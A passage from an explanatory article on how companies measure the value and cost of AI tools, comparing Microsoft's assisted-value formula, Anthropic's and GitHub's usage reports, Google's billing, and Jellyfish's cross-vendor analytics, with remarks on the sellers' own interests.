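assisted value = assisted hours × hourly rate

A thousand assisted hours are therefore worth $72,000 at the default rate. If employees saved only half that time, the value is $36,000, but the dashboard would still show $72,000. The calculation counts a summary that nobody read the same as one that replaced an hour's work. It would also have hidden the time that users lost on the Excel task in the British government's small trial.

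Anthropic's reports leave the value blank, which is less convenient for a finance department but less likely to mislead it. Microsoft's formula can be useful if a company replaces the standard savings with its own measurements. Otherwise, the result mostly reflects Microsoft's assumptions.

GitHub has an advantage for programmers because it also stores the code. Its statistics can show how much of Copilot's code developers accepted. That is closer to a finished product than a count of messages, though it doesn't show what the code was worth. GitHub's budget controls are the closest to Anthropic's pools, since a company can let users share an allowance and cap individuals within it.

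Google's Workspace subscription includes Gemini, so heavy use by one employee doesn't normally raise the bill. Companies that buy Gemini models through Google Cloud pay for usage. They can set a budget, but by default it sends alerts without stopping the spending.

### Tools from independent companies

A vendor's report covers only that vendor's product. If employees move 500 tasks a month from ChatGPT to Claude, a smart report shows Claude use growing, even though the company is doing no more work with AI than before. A company that pays several vendors needs a report that covers all of them to notice this.

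Jellyfish sells analytics for software teams. According to Sacra's *Jellyfish targets board-level AI ROI*, its software combines data from GitHub, the task tracker Jira, calendars and payroll systems to estimate where engineers' time and pay go, and to check whether pull requests increase after a team adopts an AI tool. Jellyfish has added Claude Code to the tools it tracks.

This fills two gaps in a smart report, because payroll data supply the cost of employees' time and GitHub shows whether the company kept the code after the session ended. A company could also compare two vendors on similar work. If one team's AI tool costs $30 per merged change and another's costs $50, the company has a reason to look more closely, though the second team's changes may be harder.

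Independent tools work best in software engineering, where a few systems record most of the output. Even there, a company needs a comparison team to tell whether Claude caused a rise in pull requests, and it has to add the price of the tracking software to its costs.

The sellers of rival tools have interests too. Jellyfish benefits when executives worry about AI spending or use several vendors they need to compare, though it doesn't earn more when a customer uses more Claude tokens. Albarran's warning about switching costs comes from a company that sells a way to monitor vendors. Jellyfish also has a reason to show that AI tools work, since companies that give up on them no longer need to track them. Its page on Claude Code says customers are "already seeing the lift" and quotes one who praises the product.

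A company can rely less on either kind of seller by keeping its own records, since neither Anthropic nor Jellyfish decides what goes into them. Invoices from each vendor and counts of finished work from the company's existing systems are enough for a basic comparison.
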